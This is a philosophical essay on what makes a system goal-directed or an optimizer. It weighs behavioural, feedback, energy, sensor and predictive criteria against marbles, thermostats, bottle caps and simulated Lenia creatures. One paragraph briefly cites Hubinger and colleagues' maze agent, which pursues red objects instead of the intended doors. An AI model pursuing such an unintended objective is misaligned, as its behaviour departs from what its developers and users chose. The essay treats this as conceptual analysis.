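The bottle cap seems to lack persistence because it never brings back spilled water. But Bedau also describes a persistent system as one in which, within limits, an equal and opposite restoring force eventually balances any force that deflects the system. In an upside-down bottle, 20 cm of water presses on a cap 2.5 cm across with a force of about one newton, and the cap presses back just as hard. Squeezing the bottle increases both forces. Read literally, this description covers anything solid. To exclude the cap, "restoring" has to mean bringing the water back rather than stopping it from leaving.

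Lee and McShea (2020), in *Operationalizing Goal Directedness*, proposed ways to measure persistence and plasticity, and tried them on swimming bacteria and on a person following a heat gradient. They measure persistence by how much more likely something is to move towards the goal than chance would predict, and plasticity by how much further it travels for each extra unit of starting distance.

The 100-gram ball from the equation of motion scores badly on both measures. It keeps overshooting the centre, so it moves towards it only about 52% of the time, and when released 5 cm away it travels about 64 cm before it stops. In a bowl of honey, the same ball would creep straight to the centre and score almost perfectly. The scores therefore depend heavily on friction, which has little to do with whether the ball has a goal. Lee and McShea do not offer a cut-off, and they say that their measurements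 alone cannot identify a goal-directed system.

### Nagel's reason for excluding the marble

Nagel's worry that the concept would become superfluous arose because, as he conceded, nearly every process that restores an equilibrium is plastic and persistent.

Bedau adds that broken systems would have the wrong goals. If a thermostat's contact sticks, the heater never turns off. The room warms until it loses heat as fast as the heater supplies it, perhaps at 35 °C, and it returns to that temperature after someone opens and closes a window. If plasticity and persistence are enough for having a goal, this thermostat is succeeding at holding the room at 35 °C rather than failing to hold it at 20 °C.

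Another option is to say that a plastic and persistent system has a goal only if people take an interest in where it ends up. Bedau rejects this because it implies that nothing had a goal before people existed and that undiscovered species have none now. It would also mean that someone could give the marble a goal just by caring about it.

Nagel instead added the condition that the variables governing the system must be "orthogonal", or independent, which came from Gerd Sommerhoff's 1950 work on theoretical biology. Within certain limits, any value of one variable must be compatible with any value of the others at the same moment. The marble seems to fail this condition because its distance from the centre determines the pull back towards the centre (the term −k x in the equation of motion).

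Nagel contrasts this with the Watt governor, which regulates the speed of a steam engine. Two weighted arms spin with the engine. As the engine speeds up, the arms swing outwards and reduce the supply of steam. If someone disconnects the governor, the engine can run at any speed whatever the spread of the arms, because no known law of nature connects the two.

In *Reflections on Ernest Nagel's 1977 Dewey Lectures Teleology Revisited*, Suppes (2012) points out that the word "known" makes independence relative to the state of science, a consequence Nagel was willing to accept. This is open to the objection behind Babcock's bacterium example, that a discovery in physics would not change the system itself. Nagel had left open in 1961 whether the distinction always has an objective basis.

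### Counting the causes

Bedau found it unclear which variables Nagel wanted to be independent, so he tested six versions of the condition. The simplest requires that at least two independent variables govern the system. He thinks this version excludes the marble and the simple pendulum.

Even that exclusion depends on what counts as a governing variable. A marble's position along one line through the centre of the bowl is independent of its position along another, and both are independent of its speed. The exclusion works only if governing variables must be forces or other causes, rather than any quantities that describe the marble.

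Bedau's own objection is that slightly more complicated pendulums meet this requirement. One hangs from a rubber band whose length changes with the temperature. Another hangs from a balloon, so gravity's pull on it varies with altitude. Temperature and air pressure can't be worked out from gravity, so each pendulum has two independent variables. It would be strange if these changes gave the pendulum a goal, since they can be tiny. Gravity falls by only about 0.3% over the first 10 km of a balloon's ascent. Bedau adds that most real pendulums also meet the requirement, because their length, mass or air resistance varies. A bowl floating on a pond meets it too, as does a bowl that holds a melting marble.

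This version is still outcome-based, because an observer could warm the pendulum or carry it up a mountain and record how it moves, without taking it apart.

Temperature and altitude alter the pendulum's motion but do not bring the bob back. A stricter version therefore requires at least two independent *restoring* forces. It excludes both pendulums, because only gravity returns the bob, and includes the blood system, which is restored by the kidneys and the muscles. But it also includes a pendulum with a steel bob and a magnet underneath, since gravity and magnetism both pull the bob back. Bedau comments that adding a magnet to a pendulum does not give it a goal.

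The stricter version also has trouble with an ordinary thermostat, which controls only a heater. If the room is too warm, the thermostat can only leave the heater off while heat escapes through the walls, so it has two restoring forces only if the cold air outside counts as one of them. A thermostat that also ran an air conditioner would clearly pass. The stricter version is also no longer easy to apply from outside the system. Someone who pushed the steel bob would measure a single combined pull, and would usually have to remove the magnet or look for it to discover that the pull has two sources.

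Gravity and magnetism do not work together, which may be why the magnetic pendulum is not goal-directed. Bedau's next version therefore requires the independent restoring variables to be *coordinated*. This excludes all three pendulums, but unfortunately it also excludes the blood system, because the kidneys and the muscles each respond to the concentration of water in the blood and not to each other. Bedau also says that some complex equilibrium systems, which he describes in another paper, would meet this requirement.

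Whether the parts of a system are coordinated depends on how the system is organized internally. Two organs that respond separately to the blood could behave exactly like two organs that exchange signals, and an observer might have to cut the connection between them to tell the difference.

### Separating the disturbance from the correction

The first three versions require independence among the causes that govern a system or restore it. The fourth, suggested by Nagel's remarks about pendulums, requires the variables that deflect the system to be independent of those that restore it. This version excludes the marble and all the pendulums, because the size and direction of the displacement determine the force that corrects it.

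A goal-directed system has to match its corrections to the disturbances. A room that loses 100 watts of heat for every degree it is warmer than the outside air needs 1,000 watts of heating to stay at 20 °C when it is 10 °C outside, and 2,000 watts when it is 0 °C. A heater that supplied the same amount in all weather would satisfy the independence condition, but it would not keep the room at 20 °C. The condition therefore contradicts the requirement of persistence.

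The philosopher Andrew Woodfield pressed this criticism, and Nagel responded in 1977 with the fifth version. It requires the deflecting and restoring variables to be independent, apart from any balance that the system itself brings about. The Watt governor passes because disconnecting it removes the link between the engine's speed and its steam supply. The thermostat likewise passes because a cold room no longer affects the heater if someone cuts the wire to the heater.

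Nagel thought that a law of nature returns the marble, whereas the governor's construction regulates the engine. But the marble's return also depends on the bowl being intact. Bedau concludes that the marble passes the test, because laws and structure both contribute, as they do in the steam engine. If persistence includes the cap's push against the water, the cap passes too, because the push disappears when someone unscrews the cap.

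This version refers explicitly to internal organization, since applying it requires taking the system apart or knowing how its parts fit together, but it still doesn't exclude the marble. A definition that uses structural facts therefore solves the equilibrium problem only if it uses the right ones.

Tugby is more favourable to Nagel and thinks the independence condition appears to exclude the marble. He suggests negative feedback could be the mechanism that satisfies the condition. He also reports another proposal, that goal-directed systems have distinct parts that contribute differently to the goal, whereas a typical ball is the same all the way through. But a marble could have a steel core and a glass shell without gaining a goal, so distinct parts would not be enough unless they made the right contributions.

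### Making the connection less direct

Bedau's sixth version comes from the philosopher Robert Van Gulick. It requires that the causal connection between the deflecting and restoring variables not be "simple and direct". This excludes the marble and seems to include the blood system, a guided missile and a woodpecker looking for grubs. The requirement is also structural, because an observer has to trace the steps between a disturbance and its correction.

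Bedau challenges this requirement by describing an increasingly absurd pendulum. A steel bob hangs on a rubber band from a balloon, above an electromagnet. The whole thing hangs from the bob of a second pendulum, inside a chamber without gravity. A distant waterfall powers the magnet, and the number of vehicles on the Golden Gate Bridge controls the temperature, which changes the length of the rubber band. Bedau argues that no amount of complexity in these connections would give the pendulum a goal.

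The example is less convincing than it looks because pushing the bob still changes the magnet's pull on it directly, even though the waterfall and the traffic affect the strength of the magnet and the length of the band. A defender of the condition could say that the complications have to come *between* the disturbance and the correction. For example, the bob's movement could turn a dial that adjusts the current in the magnet. But that would be a feedback device, and many people would be willing to say that it had a goal.

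A different example avoids this reply. Suppose long, winding pipes join the bottoms of 20 open water tanks in a row. If someone empties a bucket into the first tank, its level rises and then falls as the water spreads along the row, until all the levels are equal again. The correction passes through 20 tanks and a great deal of pipe, but the tanks are no more goal-directed than a single puddle. A thermostat's correction passes through only the strip, the contact and the heater. If indirectness made a system goal-directed, the tanks would qualify more readily than the thermostat.

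The failure of six conditions doesn't prove that a seventh would fail. Bedau says he gives a general argument elsewhere against any condition of this kind. He also thinks definitions based on internal causes, such as negative feedback, face similar problems.

### Asking whether anything benefits

Bedau himself argues that marbles and pendulums lack goals because their behaviour benefits nothing. A woodpecker benefits from finding grubs, and the users of a steam engine benefit from its steady speed. In his sense, something benefits if the behaviour promotes its interests, which it must have regardless of what anyone else thinks of it. Water is good for a plant in this way. The vortex in a draining bath also needs a constant supply of water, but the water is not good for the vortex because the vortex has no interests.

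Bedau tests the diagnosis with two examples in which the marble has a use. In one, a creature's balance organ consists of a marble-like object in a bowl-like one, and the creature keeps its balance if the object stays at the bottom. In the other, people put a marble and bowl on a surface to find out how stable the surface is. Bedau thinks that in both cases the marble acquires a function and becomes part of a goal-directed system, although it moves just as it did before. He argues that the complexity of the creature or the user doesn't explain the difference, because a complicated solar system could contain a simple equilibrium system without either of them having a goal.

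The diagnosis doesn't exclude the bottle cap, which benefits anyone who carries a bottle in a rucksack. The thermostat benefits the people in the house, and even the plain marble can be useful if someone keeps it in a bowl so that nobody treads on it. Bedau presents value as necessary but not sufficient, so he need not say that all three have goals. But persistence and plasticity then have to exclude the cap, and nothing in his account excludes the useful marble. He could say that the cap and the marble, like the measuring instrument, are only parts of larger systems that include their users. That is plausible, but it doesn't settle whether the cap itself is optimizing.

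Requiring behaviour to be valuable may also exclude too much. The maze agent that Hubinger and colleagues imagine heads for red objects instead of doors, which benefits nobody. Bedau allows that it may be enough if an appropriate person believed or intended that the behaviour would be valuable, but nobody intended this behaviour. The agent therefore fails the condition unless it has interests of its own, however skilfully it reaches the red objects. Anyone worried about AI systems with objectives that nobody chose would need a definition that includes this agent.

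### Goals that nothing ever reaches

Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, concludes that behavioural accounts have failed, and the marble is only one of his reasons. Another is that these accounts can't single out the goal of a process, since the same behaviour usually fits several goals. They are also hard to apply to goals that a system never reaches. A salmon may swim towards the stream where it hatched even though the stream has dried up. Since no route leads there, the salmon can't show that it would reach the stream by several different routes.

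People are also an awkward case, because someone may pursue a goal briefly and give up after a setback, which is the opposite of persistence. Yet most theorists count deliberate human action as goal-directed. Okasha suspects they do so because of the thoughts behind it, rather than because it resembles the regulation of body temperature.

The same difficulty arises in AI research. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that, without further qualification, the behavioural measure by MacDermott and colleagues counts an agent as directed towards anything it cannot influence. For example, if a mouse is in a grid without cheese, the measure cannot distinguish wandering at random from looking for cheese.

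The natural repair is to ask what the system would do in other conditions, as with the cat at the mousehole. In Tugby's counterexample, the cat does want a mouse, but its owner would offer it salmon as soon as one appeared. The cat would then ignore the mouse, and anyone applying the test would wrongly conclude that it had never wanted one. A defender could require the cat's desires to stay the same in the imagined situation, but then the definition depends on facts about the cat's mind. The defender could instead require that there be no obstacles. But if an obstacle is anything that stops the cat from catching the mouse, the definition means only that the cat would catch it unless something stopped it, which is trivially true and applies equally to a rock.

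Okasha accepts that hypothetical behaviour may help, but he prefers to appeal directly to what is inside the system. Nagel resisted this because people can recognize goal-directed behaviour without seeing any internal program. Okasha replies that Nagel confuses what makes something goal-directed with how people find out that it is. Dovetail draws the same distinction between defining optimization and detecting it.

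He sees two remaining possibilities. Either every goal-directed process depends on an inner state that represents the goal and helps to bring it about, or people project goals onto nature. In favour of projection, he points out that the supposed examples have little in common. Learning how a tadpole becomes a frog reveals nothing about how a salmon finds its stream. Psychological studies also suggest that people tend from a young age to see purposes where there are none. The examples may share only the fact that they look to people as if something were aiming at the result.

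Projection would explain why philosophers agreed about the marble but could not find a condition that excluded it. The marble may not provoke this reaction in most people. Bedau's complaint that goals would depend on the existence of human beings is weaker here, because someone who accepts projection already denies that goals are objective features of the world.

### Replies since 2022

Tugby has since defended a third possibility, that goal-directedness is a real property of certain complex systems but can't be defined in simpler terms. He doubts that simple goal-directed systems literally contain representations. His proposal avoids the counterexamples to definitions, but it provides no test for goal-directedness, so other evidence would have to settle whether the marble is goal-directed.

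Hill, Oderberg and colleagues (2025), in *Mistakes in action*, argue against putting any mechanism into the definition. Birds might build nests by following simple rules or by using memory and learning. If a definition required one or the other, philosophers would be answering a question that biologists should investigate. Hill and colleagues add standards of success to Nagel's account, since a goal-directed action can be too early, too weak or mistaken. When someone is injured, for example, platelets clot the blood in response to part of the protein collagen, which injuries reliably expose, and not to the injury itself. Relying on such *markers* makes mistakes possible, because a marker can appear without the thing it usually indicates.

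This distinguishes the thermostat from the marble rather well. The metal strip's temperature is a marker for the room's temperature, so a lamp next to the strip can mislead the thermostat. Nothing can mislead the marble, because it responds to the slope under it, which doesn't stand for anything else. But the lamp causes a mistake only if the thermostat is supposed to regulate the temperature of the room and not that of the strip. Survival can supply that standard for an organism, but for a thermostat it has to come from the people who use it, which brings back Bedau's appeal to value.

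Other writers have looked for more complex behaviour. *Agency, Goal-Directed Behavior, and Part-Whole Relationships in Biological Systems* emphasizes detours, in which a system moves away from its destination in order to get closer later. A marble that only rolls downhill seems to fail this test. Rivers, though, often flow away from the sea where hills block a direct route. Whether this counts as a detour depends on the variable chosen, since the river gets farther from the sea but never higher above it. *Mind Everywhere* keeps persistence and plasticity but adds other criteria, including information processing, sensation and learning. The marble has none of those three, but showing that a system processes information may require looking inside it.

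Even if no pattern of behaviour can define goal-directedness, behaviour could still be good evidence of the mechanism behind it. In *DiFrisco and Gawne response*, a reply to sceptics about biological agency, the science writer Philip Ball imagines simple inorganic particles that appear to chase one another. He argues that, barring a bizarre coincidence, they really would be goal-directed, and that investigators would surely find feedback between sensing and propulsion inside them.

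## Requiring feedback and a supply of energy

A thermostat senses the temperature, uses fuel to correct it and runs the heater for longer in colder weather. A bottle cap and a ball in a bowl do none of these things. Each difference suggests a condition for being an optimizer that the thermostat meets and the cap and ball do not.

### How a thermostat holds a temperature

In a traditional thermostat, the metal strip is the sensor and the dial sets the target temperature. Turning the dial moves the electrical contact toward or away from the strip, so the gap between them depends on the difference between the actual temperature and the target. The strip switches on the heater, the heater warms the room, and the strip responds to that warmth, which completes the feedback loop.

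The room in the earlier example loses 100 watts for every degree it is warmer than the air outside. With a 3,000-watt heater, at 20 °C inside and 0 °C outside, it gains 1,000 watts overall when the heater is on and loses 2,000 when it is off. If warming the room and its contents by one degree takes a million joules, the heater needs about 17 minutes to raise the temperature from 19.5 °C to 20.5 °C, and the room then takes about 8 minutes to cool again. The heater is on two thirds of the time, so it supplies 2,000 watts on average, which matches the loss.

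At −10 °C outside, the room loses 3,000 watts and the heater never turns off. In colder weather the thermostat cannot keep the room at 20 °C. At −15 °C, for example, the room settles at 15 °C. The thermostat also fails when it is warmer than 20 °C outside, because it can only leave the heater off.

Some controllers vary the heat smoothly instead of switching it on and off. Suppose one supplies 3,000 watts for each degree that the room is below 20 °C, up to the heater's limit. The room then settles at 19.7 °C when it is 10 °C outside and at 19.4 °C when it is 0 °C. It never reaches 20 °C, because at that temperature the controller would supply no heat. Weinberger (2025), in *Homeostasis and Causal Control*, points out that the Watt governor likewise lets an engine's speed vary slightly with the workload, although textbooks often describe it as keeping the speed constant. Engineers did not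 build controllers that remove this kind of error until the 1920s. Cruise control in cars uses such a controller.

### Why early cyberneticists required feedback

Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow argued in 1943 that purposeful behaviour requires negative feedback. They reasoned that nothing can steer towards a goal unless signals from the goal guide it at some point, as a ship's sound guides a homing torpedo. This let scientists discuss purpose in machines without supposing that the future causes the present. In *A Matter of Time*, López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026) credit cybernetics, the study of control in machines and animals, with helping to separate goal-directedness from conscious intention and from an outside designer.

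Requiring feedback excludes some systems that seem to deserve inclusion. The 1943 paper mentions a snake that strikes at a frog and gets no further signals from it once the strike has begun. Some heating systems measure the temperature outdoors rather than in the room. One that supplied 100 watts for each degree below 20 °C outside would keep this room at 20 °C, as long as the weather didn't demand more than the heater's maximum power. Engineers call this feedforward control. It cannot correct errors, so if someone opens a window, the room cools and the heat output stays the same. A program that finds the minimum of a function by algebra also works without feedback.

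Requiring feedback also fails to exclude the ball if the term has its broad mathematical meaning. In that sense, a variable is subject to negative feedback if moving it away from equilibrium changes its rate of change in a way that brings it back. Weinberger observes that a pendulum has this kind of feedback, and so does a bath with the tap running and the plug out. If someone pours in an extra bucket of water, the greater depth raises the pressure at the drain, and water leaves faster until the old depth returns. The term −kx in the ball's equation of motion likewise brings the ball back towards equilibrium.

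Weinberger thinks the more distinctive thing the governor does is match the supply of steam to the engine's changing workload. But in his example of the bath, the outflow also comes to match the inflow, so matching doesn't separate controllers from simpler systems either. The narrower definition of negative feedback, in which a *measured* departure from a set value causes a correction, does exclude the ball, but it is hard to say what counts as measuring.

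### Control and equilibrium

William Powers developed *perceptual control theory*, which explains behaviour as the control of what an organism senses. Powers (1994), in *Perceptual Control Theory at 40*, says that a system controls a variable if it acts to keep the variable in an arbitrary state despite unpredictable influences of comparable size. His example of equilibrium without control is a seesaw with a heavy child at one end and a light child at the other. The forces balance when the heavy child's end rests on the ground, but nobody is controlling the angle.

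An adult then pushes down on the light child's end, harder when the board slopes towards the heavy child and more gently when it slopes the other way, until the board is level. The forces balance again, but the angle at which they balance now depends on the adult, who can also choose an angle other than level. The adult gets the energy to push from food and sees the board by reflected light, which exerts no measurable force on the adult or the board.

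Powers argues that a purely mechanical substitute, such as a weight that a cable drags towards the lighter child, would fail because it has no energy supply of its own. But a passive device could keep the board nearly level. If the children differ by 10 kg and sit 1.5 metres from the pivot, a 500 kg weight fixed to the board one metre below the pivot would make it settle less than two degrees from level and return there after a push. A large enough weight would bring it as close to level as desired. Someone who measured only the angle could mistake this for control.

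In *The Dispute Over Control Theory*, Powers (1993) also distinguishes what a system controls from what it does. In a heated house, the controlled variable is the temperature of a room, not the heat coming out of the furnace. The heat has to vary to keep the temperature steady. Strictly, a control system controls only what it senses, so a lamp that warms the thermostat's strip can leave the rest of the room cold.

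This makes it hard to infer a controller's internal workings from its behaviour. For each degree it gets colder outside, the thermostat's average heat output rises by 100 watts, a figure set by how much heat the walls lose. A good electronic controller or a careful person with a stove would produce almost the same relationship. Powers (1978), in *Quantitative Analysis of Purposive Systems*, calls this a behavioural illusion and gives the example of a bird that turns its head to follow a bug. How far the head turns for a given movement of the bug depends on the geometry of sight, so we can learn little about the bird's nervous system from it.

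### Drawing on a supply of energy

The adult at the seesaw and the thermostat both draw on a supply of energy. Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow had already classified behaviour by its source of energy. They called it *active* if the object itself supplies the energy for its output, and *passive* if the energy comes directly from the input. When someone pushes a ball up the wall of a bowl, its return is passive, because the push supplies the energy. In their classification, only active behaviour could be purposeful.

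Heylighen's definition in *The Meaning and Origin of Goal-Directedness* (2022) includes a similar condition. He interprets a goal as an attractor far from equilibrium, so the system needs a continuing flow of energy to stay there. A ball at the bottom of a bowl and a cap on a bottle need no energy to stay where they are, but a room at 20 °C on a freezing day needs 2,000 watts of heating. The thermostat therefore meets this condition, and *The Origins of Goal-Directedness*, a page by Heylighen's research centre, CLEA, lists thermostats among goal-directed systems.

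Cool, Hartl and colleagues (2026) report in *Agnosiophobia in a virtual agent* that Heylighen justifies the restriction by saying that a ball returning to the bottom of a bowl does not show "what we would intuitively see as goal-directedness". This comes close to choosing a condition because it gives the desired result. That would be less of a problem if the condition also gave good results for other systems.

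A candle flame meets the condition. A candle that burns six grams of wax an hour releases about 70 watts, and the heat melts more wax, which the wick draws up to the flame. If a draught bends the flame, it straightens once the air is still, so it returns to a state that only a flow of energy can maintain. López-Díaz and Gershenson group flames and hurricanes with thermostats and cells as systems that can all show stable behaviour, and conclude that the tendency to return to an attractor is too permissive a test of agency.

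Some people might say that a flame has the goal of burning, but it is harder to say that a table-tennis ball floating above a hairdryer has a goal. The stream of air holds the ball up and pushes it back towards the middle if someone nudges it. The ball behaves much like a ball in a bowl, except that keeping it in place requires moving air and electricity.

The condition also does not distinguish a working thermostat from one with a stuck contact, or from a heater left on. The heater needs a constant supply of energy to keep the room at 35 °C, so it meets the condition too. The condition requires a system to use energy, but not to adjust that use to the circumstances.

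An observer can often test the energy condition without opening the system, for example by turning off the gas in the street and waiting to see whether the room cools. In that respect the condition is outcome-based. But whether the energy comes from *outside* depends on where the system's boundary is drawn. If the system includes the fuel, a candle supplies its own energy, and so does a house with an oil tank in the cellar. Samengo (2017), in *The role of the observer in goal-directed behavior*, argues more generally that whether a physical system shows goal-directed behaviour depends on what an observer defines as the agent.

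### Simulated creatures with no energy supply

Cool and colleagues object that an energy requirement excludes too much. They studied Lenia, a computer simulation on a grid in which every cell has a value between 0 and 1. At each step, a cell's value rises or falls according to a fixed rule based on a weighted average of the values around it. Some starting patterns keep their shape as they move across the grid, and researchers call them creatures.

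The team tested four creatures in ten environments that contained hidden regions. The averages excluded cells in these regions and gave more weight to visible cells. Each creature started at the centre of each environment, once for each of 360 directions, and each run lasted 2,000 steps. Three of the four creatures tended to turn away from the hidden regions or move along their edges, although nobody had designed the rules to make them do this. The best survivor, the Orbium, began to turn before its body reached a hidden region, because the averages at its edge already covered some hidden cells. The fourth creature usually died when it met a hidden region.

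To find out why, the researchers placed a hidden patch, three cells by three, at each point of each creature's body. The creatures turned away from the side with the patch. Large turns happened only after long recoveries that badly distorted the creature's shape. The patch positions that caused large turns were next to positions where a patch killed the creature or changed it into something else.

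Cool and colleagues explain this in terms of attractors. A creature tends to return to its shape, but its heading can change because it is the same creature whichever way it faces. After a severe disturbance pushes it close to the edge of its basin of attraction, it may recover its shape but face a new direction. The fourth creature's heading could also change, but disturbances along most of its front were fatal, so it rarely turned.

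These creatures meet many of the traditional criteria for goal-directedness, but the rules of Lenia include nothing that corresponds to energy. Heylighen's condition therefore excludes them however rich their behaviour is. The objection is stronger for ordinary software. A chess program is a clear optimizer, and nothing in its code represents energy. Counting the electricity that runs the computer wouldn't distinguish the chess program from a screensaver, which also uses electricity.

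The study is weaker evidence that the creatures have goals. Their shapes return after a disturbance, but a ball in a bowl also returns to its position. Cool and colleagues accept the comparison and suggest placing both on one scale based on features of their attractors, such as how many ways a system can change without leaving its attractor. They leave open whether such features could provide a general measure. Even a ball in a long, level gutter can change without leaving its attractor. If someone pushes it diagonally, it returns to the lowest line of the gutter but comes to rest farther along.

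### Holding a part's response fixed

The removal test compares a system with its absence, while another test leaves everything in place but stops one part from responding. When it is 10 °C outside, the smoothly varying heater supplies 968 watts. If the outside temperature then drops to 0 °C, the room cools by 10 degrees with the heater's output fixed at that level, but by only about a third of a degree if the heater can respond. The response makes the room about 31 times less sensitive to the outside temperature.

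Powers's equations give the same figure. If the room is one degree colder, the controller supplies another 3,000 watts, enough to eventually warm the room by 30 degrees if nothing else changed. Powers calls this product of effects around the loop the *loop gain*. Here it is −30, and the minus sign means the effect opposes the original change. The loop reduces the effect of a disturbance to 1/(1 + 30), or about 3%, of what it would otherwise be. Powers also measured people using a control stick to keep a bar of light in place on a screen, and their loop gain was typically −30 or stronger.

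The test excludes a rigid cap, because the cap never moves and fixing it in position changes nothing. It also excludes the bowl, because the ball still returns when the bowl is fixed in position. Unlike the energy condition, the test excludes a heater that someone has left on, since its output is already constant. It includes a builder, who would achieve little by repeating yesterday's movements after a wall had fallen down. It also includes a chess program, which would soon lose or attempt an illegal move if it replayed its moves from an earlier game.

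These conclusions depend on which quantity counts as the response. A cap pushes back harder when someone squeezes the bottle. If its force stayed the same, the water would push it off. Similarly, the net force on a ball at rest in the bowl is zero, and if it stayed at zero after someone moved the ball, the ball would not return. When force counts as the response, the cap and the bowl respond just as the thermostat does.

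One way to avoid this is to fix only the states of parts, such as a cap's position or whether a switch is open, and not the forces between them. This rule can be justified without appealing to how it classifies particular systems, because a force between two objects belongs to both of them and so isn't one part's response. The rule excludes the cap and the bowl, but it still admits the bath with the running tap. The bath's depth is a state of the water, which is one of the system's parts, and Weinberger notes that fixing that depth would stop the bath from settling where outflow equals inflow.

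An observer can run the test without knowing the system's internals if the part in question is a separate box whose output anyone can record. For example, the observer could replace the thermostat and heater with a plain heater that repeats their past output. But fixing a switch inside the box alters a part, so that comparison is structural. The hidden Go player is also a problem for this test. If someone made the first player repeat old moves, Shin Jinseo would step in and win, so the first player's responses would seem to make no useful difference.

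### Looking for a sensor

An ice-water bath is a harder case than the ball because it regulates temperature as well as many thermostats do. Melting a kilogram of ice takes about 334,000 joules, so a 100-watt heater can run for about 56 minutes in a stirred bath of a kilogram of ice and a litre of water while the temperature stays at 0 °C. If someone adds 200 grams of water at 80 °C, about 200 grams of ice melts and the bath returns to 0 °C. If someone cools the bath, water freezes and releases heat. The bath therefore corrects errors in both directions, which a thermostat with only a heater cannot do.

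Holding the response fixed does not exclude the bath, because if the ice could not melt, the 100-watt heater would warm the bath by about one degree a minute. It is unclear whether the bath meets the energy condition. In surroundings at 0 °C, it is at equilibrium and needs no supply of energy, but in a warm kitchen it gradually uses up its ice, much as a heating system uses up the oil in its tank.

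The bath seems to differ from the thermostat because it has no sensor. Powers's account of the seesaw suggests what a sensor is. The adult takes in a tiny amount of energy from the light and uses it to direct a much larger amount from another source. The metal strip likewise absorbs very little heat but switches 3,000 watts. The ice directs no other source of energy, since the heat that melts it is the same heat it removes from the water.

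A sensor need not be a separate component. Many car engines have a thermostat that contains a capsule of wax. As the engine warms up, the wax melts, expands and opens a valve that lets hot coolant reach the radiator. The wax melts just as the ice does, but the small amount of heat it absorbs controls a far larger flow of heat. Likewise, Weinberger notes that the angle of the Watt governor's arms both registers the engine's speed and sets the supply of steam.

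| System | Draws on a supply of energy | Fixing a part's response disables it | Has a sensor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottle cap | No | No | No |
| Ball in a bowl | No | No | No |
| Heater left on | Yes | No | No |
| Bath with a running tap | Yes | Yes | No |
| Ice-water bath | Depends on the surroundings | Yes | No |
| Thermostat | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Builder | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Requiring a sensor classifies systems most plausibly, but the requirement concerns their internal structure. Suppose one sealed box contains an ice bath and another contains a refrigerator that holds its contents at 0 °C. Both could absorb 100 watts for half an hour without warming up, so a record of their temperatures would not distinguish them. Tests from outside can still provide evidence. A 40-watt lamp beside a thermostat's strip can turn off a 3,000-watt heater, whereas the same lamp shining on an ice bath can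 melt only 40 watts' worth of ice. An effect so much larger than its cause suggests a sensor, but the observer will see it only if they happen to warm the right spot.

A sensor alone is not enough, since an automatic door has one but doesn't hold anything steady. Adding a correcting loop and an energy supply gives the engineer's idea of a feedback controller, which includes the thermostat. But this is too narrow for a general definition of optimization, because it excludes Flint's square-root program, which senses nothing outside itself, and the program that uses algebra, which has no loop.

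López-Díaz and Gershenson would still not call the thermostat an agent, because its users decide what it is for, whereas an organism's processes help to keep the organism going. This is a reasonable way to distinguish machines from living things, but it doesn't show that the thermostat isn't an optimizer. A chess program is an optimizer even though programmers decided that it should try to win.

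## Asking whether a goal predicts better than a mechanism

A thermostat turns the heater on at 19.5 °C and off at 20.5 °C. Someone who knows this rule gains little by adding that the thermostat wants the room to be at 20 °C. Few people could predict a chess program's moves from its code, but anyone can predict that it will try to win. Perhaps something is an optimizer only if describing it by a goal predicts its behaviour better, or more briefly, than describing how it works.

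Yudkowsky included a condition of this kind in *Measuring Optimization Power*. Naming a goal must shorten the description of what happens, and no description that leaves goals out can be better. His example is a coin that always lands heads. We don't need to suppose that the coin wants to land heads, because "it always lands heads" is simpler and predicts the same thing.

The bottle cap fails this condition because it is easier to describe as a rigid object. "A rigid disc blocks the neck" predicts that the water stays in when the bottle tips over, that the cap comes off if someone unscrews it, and that it does nothing if the bottle cracks. "The cap wants to keep the water in" suggests that it would resist being unscrewed or try to cover the crack. The ball also fails. If the wall of the bowl has a dent, "it rolls downhill" correctly predicts that the ball may stop there, whereas "it wants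 to reach the bottom" suggests that it would try to climb out.

If a short statement of the outcome were always enough to make a goal unnecessary, the reasoning in the coin example would also dismiss a chess program's goal, because "the program always wins" is also short. A goal is worth mentioning only if it helps predict more than the final result. For example, knowing that a chess program is trying to win lets an observer predict that it will not give away its queen for nothing.

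### The intentional stance

In *True Believers*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1981) distinguishes three ways of predicting what a thing will do. The *physical stance* uses the thing's physical make-up and the laws of physics. The *design stance* assumes that it will work as its designer intended, which is how people know when an alarm clock will ring without knowing what is inside. The *intentional stance* treats it as a rational agent. The observer works out what it ought to believe, given its situation, and what it ought to want, then predicts that it will act on those beliefs and desires.

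Dennett applies the intentional stance to a thermostat, which turns off the boiler as soon as it "comes to believe" that the room is warm enough. The lamp next to the metal strip can then be described as giving the thermostat a false belief about the room. He also applies the stance to lightning. An electrician told him that lightning always wants the best path to the ground but sometimes gets tricked into taking a worse one, and thinking this way helped the electrician protect a water pump. A ball that gets stuck in a dent on its way to the bottom of a bowl could also be described as having been tricked.

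Dennett accepts a strategy for predicting people only if it works, which rules out astrology. He holds that a system has beliefs, in the fullest sense, if the intentional stance yields many reliable predictions of its behaviour. Its beliefs are then an objective matter, although an observer can discern them only by adopting the stance.

The lightning example shows that the stance can be useful even when there is a good physical explanation. The test for optimizers therefore has to compare the two.

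### One mechanism or many

In *Folk-Psychological Explanations*, the philosopher Jonathan Bennett compares a mechanical description of a thermostat with one that gives it a goal. The mechanical description is a single rule, that the thermostat closes its switch at 66 °F and opens it at 70 °F. This rule covers everything covered by the goal description, "it does what it can to keep the room close to 68 °F". Bennett concludes that the goal description is false, though philosophers can learn from it.

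Under Bennett's *unity condition*, a system has a goal only if the goal unites behaviour that no single mechanical rule covers. An animal looking for food may run, dig, climb or keep still, in response to various sights, sounds and smells. "It will go after that rabbit somehow" describes a pattern that a rule about particular muscles and smells would miss. Bennett would not credit a chameleon with the goal of catching flies, even though it seems to have one, if one simple mechanism linked the fly's position to the tongue's movement. He treats the condition as a matter of degree, so a system with a handful of mechanisms partly meets it.

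The cap, the ball and the thermostat all fail this condition, and the builder passes. Flint's square-root program also fails, because the rule "subtract a thousandth of the slope" describes every step the program takes. This need not be a problem for Bennett's purpose, which was to determine which systems have thoughts and desires, but the condition is too strict as a definition of optimization.

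The test also relies on structural facts. Bennett points out that an animal might seem to recognize fear in others from many different signs when it is really detecting one characteristic smell. An observer may have to examine the animal's senses to find out.

### Comparing agents with devices

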